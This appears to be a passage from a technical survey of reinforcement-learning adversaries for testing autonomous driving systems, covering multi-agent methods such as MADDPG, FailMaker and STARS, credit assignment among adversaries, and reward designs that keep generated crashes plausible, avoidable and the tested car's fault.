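In theory, off-policy methods should work better when failures are rare, but few researchers have compared algorithms by the number of failures they find. Hao and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and DDPG and preferred PPO for its stability. But they measured how well each algorithm learned to imitate human driving, scored by a second network trained to distinguish real from generated behaviour, so their result doesn't show which algorithm would cause the most crashes.

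In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison. They trained a single adversary against two fixed drivers on a two-lane highway and tried PPO, SAC and a deep Q-network (DQN), which consistently did best. DQN is off-policy but has no actor. One network estimates the value of each available command, and the adversary usually takes the command with the highest value. This is practical only with a short list of commands, and this adversary had five. The replay buffer could hold 150,000 steps, enough for all 3,000 training episodes. DQN's success fits the argument for replay, but SAC also has a replay buffer and did worse, so the small set of commands probably mattered too.

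The reward may matter more than the algorithm. Humeniuk and colleagues counted only crashes in which the adversary had left the driver a safe distance. An earlier DQN adversary, rewarded for every crash, found fewer such crashes than a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of commands. Their own DQN adversary, which received a bonus only for these crashes, found more than the genetic algorithm.

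Reinforcement learning may not always be the best tool. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) studied an agent that had to find a cooperative partner among many uninterested ones. As useful encounters became rarer, methods that adjust a policy step by step from its rewards, as PPO does, had less to learn from and struggled. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps the better ones, was unaffected. In driving, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tried to replicate a result for MORLOT, a method that combines reinforcement learning with a search for many kinds of failure at once, but did not confirm that MORLOT beats random testing. In the same study, a deep reinforcement learning agent given a single objective learned an effective policy in most scenarios and clearly outperformed random testing.

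An adversary learns only from the situations it encounters in training. In the experiments by Humeniuk and colleagues, both cars always started at 25 m/s, with the adversary between about 30 and 80 metres ahead. After training, the researchers took the command sequences that had caused crashes and used a genetic algorithm to select other starting positions, speeds and lanes from which to replay them. The adversary now followed fixed commands, while the driver could still react. Training followed by replay found roughly 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than training alone, with the same total number of simulations.

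## How do several adversaries learn to work together?

An adversary that brakes in front of a driver can't also block the lane the driver would escape into. Some failures need two or three cars in the right places at the same moment. Testers could give each car its own actor, critic and reward and train them all at once with single-agent methods, but this often works badly because the traffic around each adversary keeps changing as the others learn. When the driver crashes, it may also be unclear which adversary caused it.

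### Training together, driving alone

Suppose adversary A drives ahead of the driver and adversary B drives in the next lane. If A brakes while B blocks that lane, the driver crashes. If B leaves a gap, the driver changes lanes and avoids the crash. Early in training, B blocks the lane in one attempt out of five, so with a reward of 1 for a crash, A's critic learns a value of 0.2 for braking. Later, B blocks the lane in four attempts out of five, and the value of braking rises to 0.8. If A learns from a replay buffer, most of the stored attempts still reflect the old value because they date from when B rarely blocked the lane. They still show accurately how the driver responds, since its policy is fixed, but they no longer show how B behaves.

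*Centralised training with decentralised execution* deals with this by giving the critic more information than the actor. During training, A's critic receives the observations and actions of all the adversaries, while A's actor receives only A's own observation. The critic can learn that braking is worth 1 when B blocks the lane and 0 when B doesn't, and both values stay correct however often B blocks. After training, the testers need only the actors, so each car can drive without knowing what the others observe.

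The best-known method of this kind is MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, tested in simple two-dimensional games. Each of the N agents has an actor μ_i and a critic Q_i. The program improves the actor by following the gradient

∇J(μ_i) = E[ ∇μ_i(o_i) · ∇_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) ], with a_i = μ_i(o_i)

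Here o_i is agent i's own observation, x contains all agents' observations, and E is an average over steps from the replay buffer. The second factor measures how the expected return would change if agent i changed its action slightly and the others kept their stored actions. The first factor converts this into a change in the actor's parameters.

The program trains the critic to bring Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_N) closer to the target

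y = r_i + γ Q̄_i(x′, a_1′, …, a_N′), with a_j′ = μ̄_j(o_j′) for every agent j

A prime marks the next step, and a bar marks a copy of a network that changes more slowly than the original, which steadies the target. The program computes the next actions a_j′ from the agents' recent policies instead of reading them from the buffer, so an old step in which B left a gap is still useful. It records what happened when A braked beside a gap, and the program uses B's recent policy to work out what B would do next.

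Because each agent has its own critic, the agents can have different rewards. This suits adversaries with personal goals, such as Wachi's.

Lowe and colleagues show how separate learning can fail in a game with a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks the listener should go to, and only has to name the colour. With DDPG and other single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. The speaker lost reward whenever the listener went the wrong way, even if it had named the right colour, so neither had a consistent signal to learn from. With MADDPG, the listener reached the correct landmark 84 per cent of the time.

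In another of their games, which is closer to a driving test, slow predators have to work together to catch faster prey. Predators trained with MADDPG caught DDPG-trained prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG-trained predators caught MADDPG-trained prey 10.3 times.

Larger teams are harder to train. Lowe and colleagues consider agents that choose at random between two actions and earn a reward only if they coordinate. The chance that a single attempt changes their policies in the right direction halves with each additional agent, so it is 256 times smaller for ten agents than for two. The critic's input also grows with the number of agents, so Lowe and colleagues suggest limiting it to an agent's neighbours. This would make sense on a road, where a car 300 metres away rarely matters.

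### Adding the driver to the critic

Wachi built the 2019 method FailMaker on MADDPG. The driver under test becomes agent 0, with a fixed rule μ_0, and each adversary's critic receives the driver's action along with the others:

Q_i(x, a_0, a_1, …, a_N), with a_0 = μ_0(o_0)

The target changes in the same way:

y = r_i + γ Q̄_i(x′, a_0′, a_1′, …, a_N′), with a_0′ = μ_0(o_0′)

The driver needs no slowly changing copy because it never changes, and it has no critic because it has no reward.

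If the driver's rule is deterministic and x includes the driver's observation, the driver's action gives the critic no new information. It still makes the critic's task easier, because the critic would otherwise have to learn the rule from examples, including the exact gap at which the driver starts to brake.

It also gives the training program information that no other motorist would have. Wachi argues that this isn't a serious restriction, because the people running the test are also developing the driver. Each adversary's actor still uses only its own observations, so the adversaries don't use the extra information when they cause a crash.

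### Rewarding the right car at the right moment

FailMaker has four parts, and the first is a reward that combines an adversary's own driving with the driver's failure:

r_i = r̂_i + α r̄_i

The personal reward r̂_i falls if the adversary strays from its path, arrives late or crashes. The adversary earns the adversarial reward r̄_i for making the driver fail, and α sets the weight of this reward. Without the personal reward, the adversaries simply ram the driver.

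At the end of an episode, the program can detect only whether the driver failed, so it re-runs the failed episode with the same random seed and fewer cars to find out which adversaries contributed. It first tests each adversary alone with the driver, and any that makes the driver fail is a class 1 contributor. It then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs, and if a pair makes the driver fail, both are class 2 contributors. It can continue with larger groups, but the number of re-runs grows quickly. Ten adversaries may need 10 runs alone, 45 in pairs and 120 in threes. Wachi recommends stopping early, on the grounds that traffic accidents usually involve only a few cars.

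The re-runs can make an adversary look responsible for a crash it didn't cause. The simulation is closed-loop, so removing one car changes how the others behave, and an adversary that played no part in the original crash might cause one in the re-run. Also, if the driver would have failed on an empty road, every adversary counts as a class 1 contributor. Testers could catch this second case by doing one more run without adversaries.

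FailMaker's third part spreads the reward over the episode, because a single reward at the end says little about which action mattered. It measures a car's contribution at each step by its distance from the driver:

g = exp(−β · distance)

The value g is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The biggest contributor is the car with the highest single value of g among the contributors of the lowest class. It receives a total reward of 1, divided among its steps in proportion to g. At each step, every other contributor receives its own g divided by the biggest contributor's total g, multiplied by a weight of 0.9^(k−1), where k is the receiving car's class.

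Suppose a failed episode has three steps, and adversaries A and B could each have caused the failure alone. Wachi used β = 2 in a simple two-dimensional test world, where the driver's goal was 0.7 units from the centre. With invented distances on that scale, the split is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's distance | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| A's g | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.819 | 1.322 |
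| A's reward | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| B's distance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| B's g | 0.202 | 0.301 | 0.449 | 0.952 |
| B's reward | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

A came closest, so it is the biggest contributor, and it earns most of its reward in the last step. If neither car could have caused the failure alone, both would be in class 2 and B's total would fall to 0.65. Wachi advises against making the weight much smaller, because the adversaries might then start to obstruct each other.

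Distance is a crude measure of responsibility. B would have earned 1.52, more than the "biggest" contributor, just by staying 0.2 units from the driver throughout. A car that brakes far ahead and starts a chain of reactions would earn almost nothing. The result also depends on the units. With distances in metres and β still at 2, a step spent six metres from the driver would earn less than a seventh as much as a step spent five metres away. Wachi suggests that headway or time to collision could replace distance.

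The last part is a replay buffer split by outcome. In the two-dimensional test, half of each batch came from failures for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that. Wachi found these shares by trial and error. The increase reflected how often the driver failed, which was in more than 95 per cent of test episodes once the adversaries were fully trained.

### What each part of FailMaker added

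Wachi then tested FailMaker in AirSim, Microsoft's 3D simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The adversaries tried to make the driver have an accident or arrive very late. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which each car failed.

| Training method | Driver (one adversary) | Adversary | Driver (two adversaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
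| Personal and adversarial reward | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| The same, with split buffer | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| The same, with reward allocation | 42.3 | 1.8 | 56.7 |
| With reward allocation and contributor identification | 65.6 | 2.0 | 69.2 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 2.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Spreading the reward over time made the largest difference. The split buffer did little on its own, but adding it to the other parts raised the failure rate from 65.6 to 78.1 per cent. This is probably because replaying a failure more often doesn't help much if the reward is attached to the wrong step. The pure attacker made the driver fail most often, but it failed just as often itself.

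The gain from contributor identification is harder to explain. With one adversary, a re-run with the driver and that adversary has the same cars as the original episode, so there is no credit to divide. Yet the failure rate rose by 23 points, compared with 12.5 points for two adversaries. The re-runs may have filtered out failures that depended on random noise in the adversary's actions, or results may vary this much between training runs. Either way, the one-adversary figures aren't evidence that the method divides credit well between cars.

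The driver was also very simple. It followed a path recorded from a human demonstration, using a standard formula that corrects the car according to its distance from the path and how fast that distance is changing. When another car came too close, it moved away from the nearest one. In one published example, the adversary made it hit a rock without touching anything itself. A driver that always moves away from the nearest car is easy to force into obstacles, so FailMaker might do much worse against a more capable one. Since one adversary was already enough in 78 per cent of episodes, a second could add little.

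### One policy for all the attackers

Liu and colleagues' framework, STARS, trains its attackers with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes MAPPO as ordinary PPO with a critic that can receive information about all the agents during training. Because MAPPO is on-policy, it never learns from outdated records of the other attackers' behavior.

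Yu and colleagues tested PPO on four sets of cooperative games, including StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi. In most of them, it did as well as off-policy methods or better with a comparable amount of experience, although many researchers had assumed it would need far more in multi-agent problems.

The STARS attackers share one actor network but can still behave differently because each gives the network its own observation. A car ahead of the driver might learn to slow down while one beside the driver learns to hold its position. With three attackers, the shared network also gets three training examples from every time step.

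The actor's training objective is PPO's clipped objective plus a weighted entropy term, averaged over all time steps and attackers. The critic's loss is also clipped. It is the larger of two squared errors, one using the new estimate and the other using that estimate held within ε of the old one, so moving an estimate by more than ε in one update doesn't reduce the loss any further.

Sharing a network and centralising the critic are separate choices. Yu and colleagues also tested independent PPO, in which agents can share networks but the critic receives only local observations. It did about as well as MAPPO on most StarCraft maps. The difference was larger in some games with more agents: in a battle of 27 soldiers against 30, MAPPO won 93.8 per cent of the time and independent PPO won 69.5 per cent. A central critic may not matter much with only two or three attackers on a road.

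### A penalty larger than the prize

Liu and colleagues give an attacker a reward of 10 when the driver under test collides with any car. The attacker loses 10.5 whenever it accelerates or brakes too hard, or changes lanes at all. Another small reward, based on distance, speeds up training.

The penalty for changing lanes is slightly larger than the reward for causing a crash, so an attacker that makes the driver crash by changing lanes ends up with 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 and would have done better by staying in its lane. With three attackers, the other two would still receive 10 each, so the team as a whole would gain. But each attacker's advantage depends on its own reward, so training still discourages the lane change. The attackers therefore have to cause crashes mainly through gentle changes of speed.

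Liu and colleagues criticise FailMaker's personal reward as too restrictive, arguing that it keeps adversaries from exploring many interactions and rules out many crashes for which the driver would be responsible. They add that Wachi tested only simple drivers and showed no cooperation between adversaries. The last two points are fair, but their own reward is restrictive too. Under it, even a careful lane change isn't worthwhile for an adversary, whereas FailMaker's adversaries could leave their path briefly and receive a penalty that depends on how far they stray.

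STARS produced behaviour that looks cooperative. In one case, an attacker on the main road stays a suitable distance ahead of the driver while another adjusts its speed on the slip road and merges at the right moment. The driver responds by changing lanes and hits a car slightly behind it in the next lane. In another case, two attackers occupy the lane beside a driver that is following a slower car. The driver fails to slow down and runs into the car ahead. The same trained attackers produced different traps depending on where the cars started.

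### When another attacker helps

Liu and colleagues tested four drivers in three environments. Two planned with value iteration, which calculates the best action for each of a finite set of states, and one of these used a version designed to be robust to errors in its model. The other two had been trained with reinforcement learning, one using PPO and the other a variant of DQN. Each cell gives the percentage of successful attacks with one, two and three attackers.

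| Driver | Highway | Merge | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 47.9 / 76.1 / 72.8 | 20.2 / 77.2 / 88.0 | 12.6 / 19.8 / 25.6 |
| Robust value iteration | 47.1 / 74.6 / 85.5 | 32.3 / 81.4 / 90.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 / 27.0 |
| PPO | 1.9 / 2.3 / 3.7 | 0 / 3.2 / 4.2 | 1.6 / 9.7 / 11.3 |
| DQN variant | 13.6 / 27.8 / 58.2 | 6.8 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 8.6 / 7.3 / 20.8 |

Adding an attacker raised the success rate in 21 of 24 cases and lowered it slightly in the other three. A third attacker lowered the rate from 76.1 to 72.8 per cent against value iteration on the highway, and from 27.8 to 27.0 per cent against its robust version at the roundabout. A second attacker lowered it from 8.6 to 7.3 per cent against the DQN variant at the roundabout. One possible reason is that larger teams are harder to train, as Lowe and colleagues' example suggests.

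Heavier traffic doesn't explain the increases, because Liu and colleagues turned an attacker into an ordinary background vehicle for the runs with fewer attackers. But against the two value-iteration drivers, an attacker only had to drive close by in the next lane, so two attackers had more chances to be in the right place even without coordination. The evidence for cooperation is stronger with the DQN variant, whose crashes often needed several cars at once. A better test would compare attackers that trained together with attackers that trained separately.

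Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, come close to this comparison. They chose MADDPG because it performs and converges well, but they didn't train it against the driver under test because they expected multi-agent learning to converge poorly in a full driving simulator, where the action space is huge and failures are rare. Instead, three cars learned to surround a target on an open plane with no roads, while the target learned to escape. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. In the driving simulator, the program turned the learned movements into commands such as braking or changing lanes. Once a car was close to the driver, a scripted manoeuvre based on common types of real crash took over.

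Against a rule-based driver on four-lane roads, the cooperating cars caused safety violations in 10.1 per cent of runs on a straight road, compared with 5.2 per cent for cars trained independently. At T-junctions the figures were 11.1 and 4.7 per cent. Where lanes merged, they were 11.1 and 11.0 per cent, so cooperation made almost no difference. Liang and Zheng note that merging already forces cars together, and even random driving caused violations there in 5.4 per cent of runs.

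The comparison favours the cooperating cars in two ways. First, a violation counted only if at least two surrounding cars had contributed to it, which excluded crashes caused by a single car. Second, Liang and Zheng describe the independent cars as using the same conversion into driving commands as the cooperating cars, but not the scripted manoeuvres, so some of the difference may come from the scripts.

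### Sharing experience and credit

More recent work differs mainly in how the adversaries share experience and credit. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*An Evolving Scenario Generation Method based on Dual-modal Driver Model*, 2025) use TD3 with one actor and one critic shared by all twelve trained cars. They argue that a car with its own actor would learn only from its own experience and need a long time to explore. Pooling the cars' data solves this, as it does in STARS, but TD3 can also reuse old experience.

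The cars first learn to drive normally. They then train around a fixed driver that makes its decisions with a model from game theory. A car within 22.5 metres of the driver, and no more than two lanes away, switches to an adversarial mode. In this mode, it receives its normal driving reward plus an equal share of a team reward for reducing the driver's room. For a gap beside the driver that shrinks from d₀ to d₁, the team reward is

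(d₀² − d₁²) / 400

The divisor for the gap ahead is 4,000, so closing a side gap from 10 to 8 metres earns 0.09, ten times as much as the same change in front. If two adversaries are nearby, each gets 0.045. Splitting the reward equally is much simpler than FailMaker's re-runs, but it also rewards cars that did nothing.

In 500 simulated rounds on a highway, these cars produced 429 crashes and near-crashes, compared with 129 and 145 for two other models of surrounding traffic. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence for cooperative attacks, but neither of the other models had been trained to attack. Their own analysis suggests a smaller role for cooperation. Of the 414 cases in which the adversaries were reducing the driver's room to manoeuvre, 64 per cent involved only one adversary, 31 per cent two, and 5 per cent three.

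Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, return to the question, raised in FailMaker, of what would have happened without a particular car. They use a world model, here a neural network that has learned from driving records to predict how each car will move next. The network's input includes a label marking each car as ordinary traffic or an attacker. To measure an attacker's contribution, the program switches its label to "ordinary" and runs the scene again. The car isn't removed, so the road stays as full as before.

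Let U be the driver's score, which rises with progress and falls with collisions and other safety violations. An attacker's reward combines two differences:

- its individual contribution: U with this attacker switched to ordinary, minus U with all attackers active
- the team's contribution: U with all attackers switched to ordinary, minus U with all attackers active

For example, suppose the driver scores 0.9 in ordinary traffic, 0.8 if only A attacks, 0.85 if only B attacks, and 0.3 if both do. A's contribution is 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55, B's is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the team's is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Each car gets substantial credit, even though neither lowers the score much alone.

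The team's contribution matters most when either attacker alone would have been enough. If the driver scores 0.3 whether A, B or both attack, switching off either car doesn't change the score, so both individual contributions are zero. Without the team term, neither car would learn that the attack worked. FailMaker instead classes each car as able to cause the failure alone.

Nie and colleagues trained their attackers against a frozen driving policy called Plan-R1. Comparison-based rewards lowered the policy's worst results more than giving every attacker the same reward did, and kept the traffic more realistic. The program allows at most two attackers and adds the second only when another network predicts that it will help. Always using two put more pressure on the policy but made the traffic less realistic.

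The attackers also affected drivers they hadn't trained against. Across seven driving policies, the average score fell from 70.2 to 67.5 out of 100. Most of the loss came from slower progress and closer encounters rather than more collisions. Plan-R1's collision score fell by less than one point, and two other policies' collision scores improved slightly when the attackers were present.

Methods for dividing credit among adversaries still aren't standard in this research. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a method for identifying which adversary contributed to a failure, but leaves dividing rewards among adversaries to future work.

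## Which failures should the adversary be rewarded for?

An adversary rewarded for every crash can just ram the driver's car, which teaches testers little. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many fields a search can almost always reach some failure. Testers therefore have to decide which crashes count before they write the reward function.

### Four demands on a failure

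The most useful failures meet four demands:

- The failure is *physically possible*: a real vehicle or pedestrian could move as the adversary did.
- It is *plausible*: a real road user might behave that way, whether from haste, inattention or malice.
- It is *avoidable*: a competent driver in the same position could have prevented it.
- It is the tested driver's *fault*: the driver broke a traffic rule or failed in a duty of care.

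A failure can meet some of these demands without the others. For example, drivers sometimes run red lights, so a crash caused by one who does is plausible, but the driver with the green light may have no time to react. If that driver had a clear view of the other car for five seconds and never braked, the crash was avoidable, although most people would still mainly blame the driver who ran the light.

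### Two crashes, worked through

Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The follower has equally good brakes and reacts after half a second. To stop, it needs

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

The follower has 135 metres in which to stop, made up of the 60-metre gap and the 75 metres that the front car covers while braking. It could therefore wait almost two seconds before braking and still avoid the crash. The car-following test by Kuutti and colleagues resembles this case.

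Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of the driver, travelling 10 m/s slower. The cars touch after 5 / 10 = 0.5 seconds, just as the driver starts to brake. Even a driver who braked instantly would need a gap of 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to lose the extra speed, so braking can't prevent this crash. Swerving wouldn't help much either, because half a second of sideways acceleration at 6 m/s² moves a car only 75 centimetres.

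Whether a crash counts as avoidable can also depend on the moment from which the testers judge it. If the follower in the first example had been only 10 metres behind, it would have crashed, because the half-second delay alone uses up 15 metres. That crash is unavoidable once the front car brakes. But it is still the follower's fault, because the follower chose to drive so close and could have prevented the crash by dropping back earlier.

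### How regulators define a preventable collision

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) explains that such a system must avoid every reasonably preventable collision. To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation proposes using "the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver". It provides driver models for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

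*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a European Commission publication, describes a test that puts a driver model in the same situation as the automated system. The system must avoid any crash that the driver model avoids. If the driver model crashes, the system only has to make the crash less severe.

Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on the model's reaction time. Suppose a car cuts in 12 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s and then holds its speed. A model that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 13.3 metres (5 for reacting and 8.3 for braking), so the crash counts as unpreventable. With a delay of 0.3 seconds it needs 11.3 metres, and the crash counts as preventable. An automated system may react faster than either model, so a crash that it was able to avoid can still count as unpreventable under a human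 benchmark.

The regulation also helps to settle fault by setting minimum following distances. The 2021 text reproduced by Lexploria requires a gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 metres. A system that follows more closely and then hits a braking car has broken a rule, regardless of how it responded just before the collision.

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers have to make a safety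 case, a structured argument backed by evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, also concerns collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. These terms correspond roughly to "plausible" and "avoidable" in the list above.

Testers can run a reference driver through each crash scenario the adversary finds and see whether that driver avoids the crash. Most of the designs below instead restrict the adversary during training, so that it doesn't spend time on crashes that the testers will discard.

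### Limiting speed and acceleration

The simplest restriction is a range for each action, such as the limits that Kuutti and colleagues placed on their lead car's speed and acceleration. This works well when the adversary can only drive straight ahead. Once it can also steer, separate limits on acceleration and steering aren't enough, because a car's sideways acceleration is its speed times its turning rate. At 30 m/s, a turning rate of 1.5 radians per second would require 45 m/s², more than four times what ordinary tyres can manage. A better limit treats the two directions together:

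a_forward² + a_sideways² ≤ (μg)²

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, and g is 9.8 m/s². On a dry road μ is a little under 1. A car braking as hard as it can has no grip left for turning.

Such limits ensure that a crash is physically possible, but not that it is plausible. An adversary can stay within them and still cross the centre line and hit an oncoming car.

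### Rewarding the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing addresses plausibility directly by searching for the most probable failure. The testers first need a model of how likely each action is in ordinary traffic. In Lee and colleagues' version, the adversary then receives:

- log p(x | s) at each ordinary step, where p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of action x in state s
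- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the first term adds up to the log-probability of everything the adversary did. Suppose the adversary can cause a crash with one swerve that has a probability of 0.0001, or with five ordinary manoeuvres that each have a probability of 0.3. The penalty is 9.2 for the swerve and 6.0 in total for the five manoeuvres, so the adversary learns the manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues don't discount later rewards, because discounting would reduce the penalty for unlikely actions that come late in the run.

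Knowing the most likely failure is useful because no other failure in the same scenario can be more probable. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue this in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, but warn that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of all the road users and may settle on a failure that is the most likely of its kind rather than overall.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at up to 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled one or two pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. A crash earned 0, and a run without a crash cost 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. At every other step the reward was

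−log(1 + M)

where M measures how far the action was from the expected one, in standard deviations. The expected pedestrian simply kept walking in the same direction at the same speed.

This is a convenient substitute for the log-probability, but it can rank behaviour in the opposite order. The penalty for one movement ten standard deviations from the mean is log 11 = 2.4, while the penalty for ten movements one standard deviation from the mean is 10 × log 2 = 6.9. Under a normal distribution, the log-probability penalty is M²/2 per movement, which gives 50 for the single large movement and 5 for the ten small ones. The substitute therefore penalises one sudden lurch less than a slight, steady drift, although the drift is far more likely.

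Deep reinforcement learning found a crash in all three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tried, with total rewards of −62, −1.7 and −52. The second reward is close to zero because the pedestrian hardly had to do anything unusual. They started four metres from the middle of the car's lane, and the car hit them when they walked straight on.

The pedestrian model is a weak point because it ignores the car. Real pedestrians look at approaching traffic, and a person who has seen the car is much less likely to step in front of it. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic model to future work.

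### Learning plausibility from human drivers

Hao and colleagues learned such a model from recorded traffic, using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), instead of writing it by hand. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One network drives, and the other is trained to distinguish that driving from the recorded human driving. The driving network is rewarded when the other misclassifies its driving as human, so its behaviour gradually becomes more human.

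They then trained the adversary with PPO and the reward

R = R_adv + 0.02 × R_nat

The adversarial part depends on the distance to the driver under test, which was d₀ at the start and is now d:

R_adv = (d₀ − d) / d₀ + c

The program keeps the distance term between −1 and 1. The collision term c is 1 if the adversary hits the driver under test, −1 if it hits another car, and 0 otherwise. The naturalness part compares the adversary's choices with those of the human-like network:

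R_nat = (25 − KL) / 25, kept between 0 and 1

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The value 25 is roughly the divergence at the start of training.

The naturalness reward had a clear effect even though its weight was only 0.02 and an adversary that stays close to the driver can earn almost 1 per step from the distance term alone. Without the naturalness reward, the adversary's acceleration ranged from −6.7 to 10.6 m/s², and almost no road car can reach the upper figure. Adding it narrowed the range to −4.9 to 6.3 m/s². The adversary still drove aggressively. An acceleration of 6.3 m/s² takes a car from standstill to 100 km/h in 4.4 seconds, and ordinary cars in the simulation stayed between −3.1 and 2.1 m/s².

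Hao and colleagues also sorted the crashes into ten types and called three of them counter-intuitive: very fast rear impacts, T-shaped collisions and rear-to-rear collisions. All three disappeared when they used the naturalness reward. This is mostly an improvement on a motorway, but T-shaped collisions are common at junctions, so testers there might want to keep them.

More generally, a model learned from ordinary traffic treats some plausible mistakes as unnatural, such as a driver looking at a phone and drifting out of the lane. Hao and colleagues left out recordings that ended in a crash or with the car off the road, so their model had no examples of the driving that leads to real accidents.

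### Deciding whose fault it was

A likely crash can still be the other road user's fault. In two of their three crosswalk scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had moved towards the car. They concluded that these crashes did not show the car's designers what to improve. In the scenario with the reward of −1.7, they blamed the car, because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The designers could fix that by making the car watch the kerb too.

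Their suggested remedy is to count only crashes for which the car is responsible. This requires a formal definition of responsibility, and the best-known candidate is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its five rules require a driver to keep a safe distance ahead and to the side, not to fight for the right of way, to be careful when visibility is poor, and to avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is

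d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at *a* until it reacts and then brakes gently at *b*, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*.

With v = u = 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 60 metres, so the follower in the first worked example is just at the limit. If the testers expect the follower to brake at 6 m/s² too, the safe distance falls to about 20 metres, and a follower 40 metres behind would no longer be at fault. RSS makes the assignment of blame explicit, but the result depends on the parameters the testers choose.

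*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) follows Koren and colleagues' suggestion by adding RSS to the stress-testing reward to identify improper behaviour by the car. In a scenario with pedestrians, testing with this reward found more relevant failures than testing with the earlier one.

### Keeping the crash avoidable

Lee and colleagues describe another way to exclude unavoidable failures. *Differential* adaptive stress testing runs two simulators in parallel, one with the system under test and one with a baseline system. The adversary earns the most reward when the system under test fails and the baseline doesn't. They used this method to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with the one it was meant to replace. If the baseline were a competent reference driver, every such failure would be avoidable, because the baseline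 avoided it. However, the search would miss avoidable failures that both drivers share.

Two methods from 2026 calculate avoidability instead. ScenePilot, by Ruan and colleagues, rewards the adversary for risky but survivable situations, using two signals at every step. The risk signal φ comes from a network that estimates how close the driver is to a crash. The feasibility score σ comes from the RSS distances, recalculated without safety margins and assuming that both cars brake instantly and as hard as possible. Roughly, σ is 1 minus the share of the necessary distance that is missing, with credit for the room the driver could gain by swerving. A negative σ means that neither braking nor steering could prevent the crash.

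The adversary solves the problem

maximise J_φ subject to J_σ ≥ ε

where J_φ and J_σ are the discounted sums of the two signals. An average over a whole run could hide a short unavoidable moment among many harmless ones, so Ruan and colleagues apply the limit step by step. If σ is below the threshold now or at the next step, the actor learns only from the feasibility signal. Otherwise it learns only from the risk signal.

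ScenePilot's score ignores reaction time, which makes it more demanding than a human benchmark. Under this score, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes need no gap between them. A 10-metre gap at 30 m/s therefore counts as solvable, although a driver with a half-second delay needs 15 metres.

Across eight kinds of traffic situation, ScenePilot's scenarios led to a crash in 89.3 per cent of runs, compared with 83.1 per cent for ChatScene, the strongest of seven other methods. ScenePilot also produced fewer simulated moments that were physically unsolvable. That comparison leaves out the last 0.8 seconds before each crash, when almost any collision is unavoidable.

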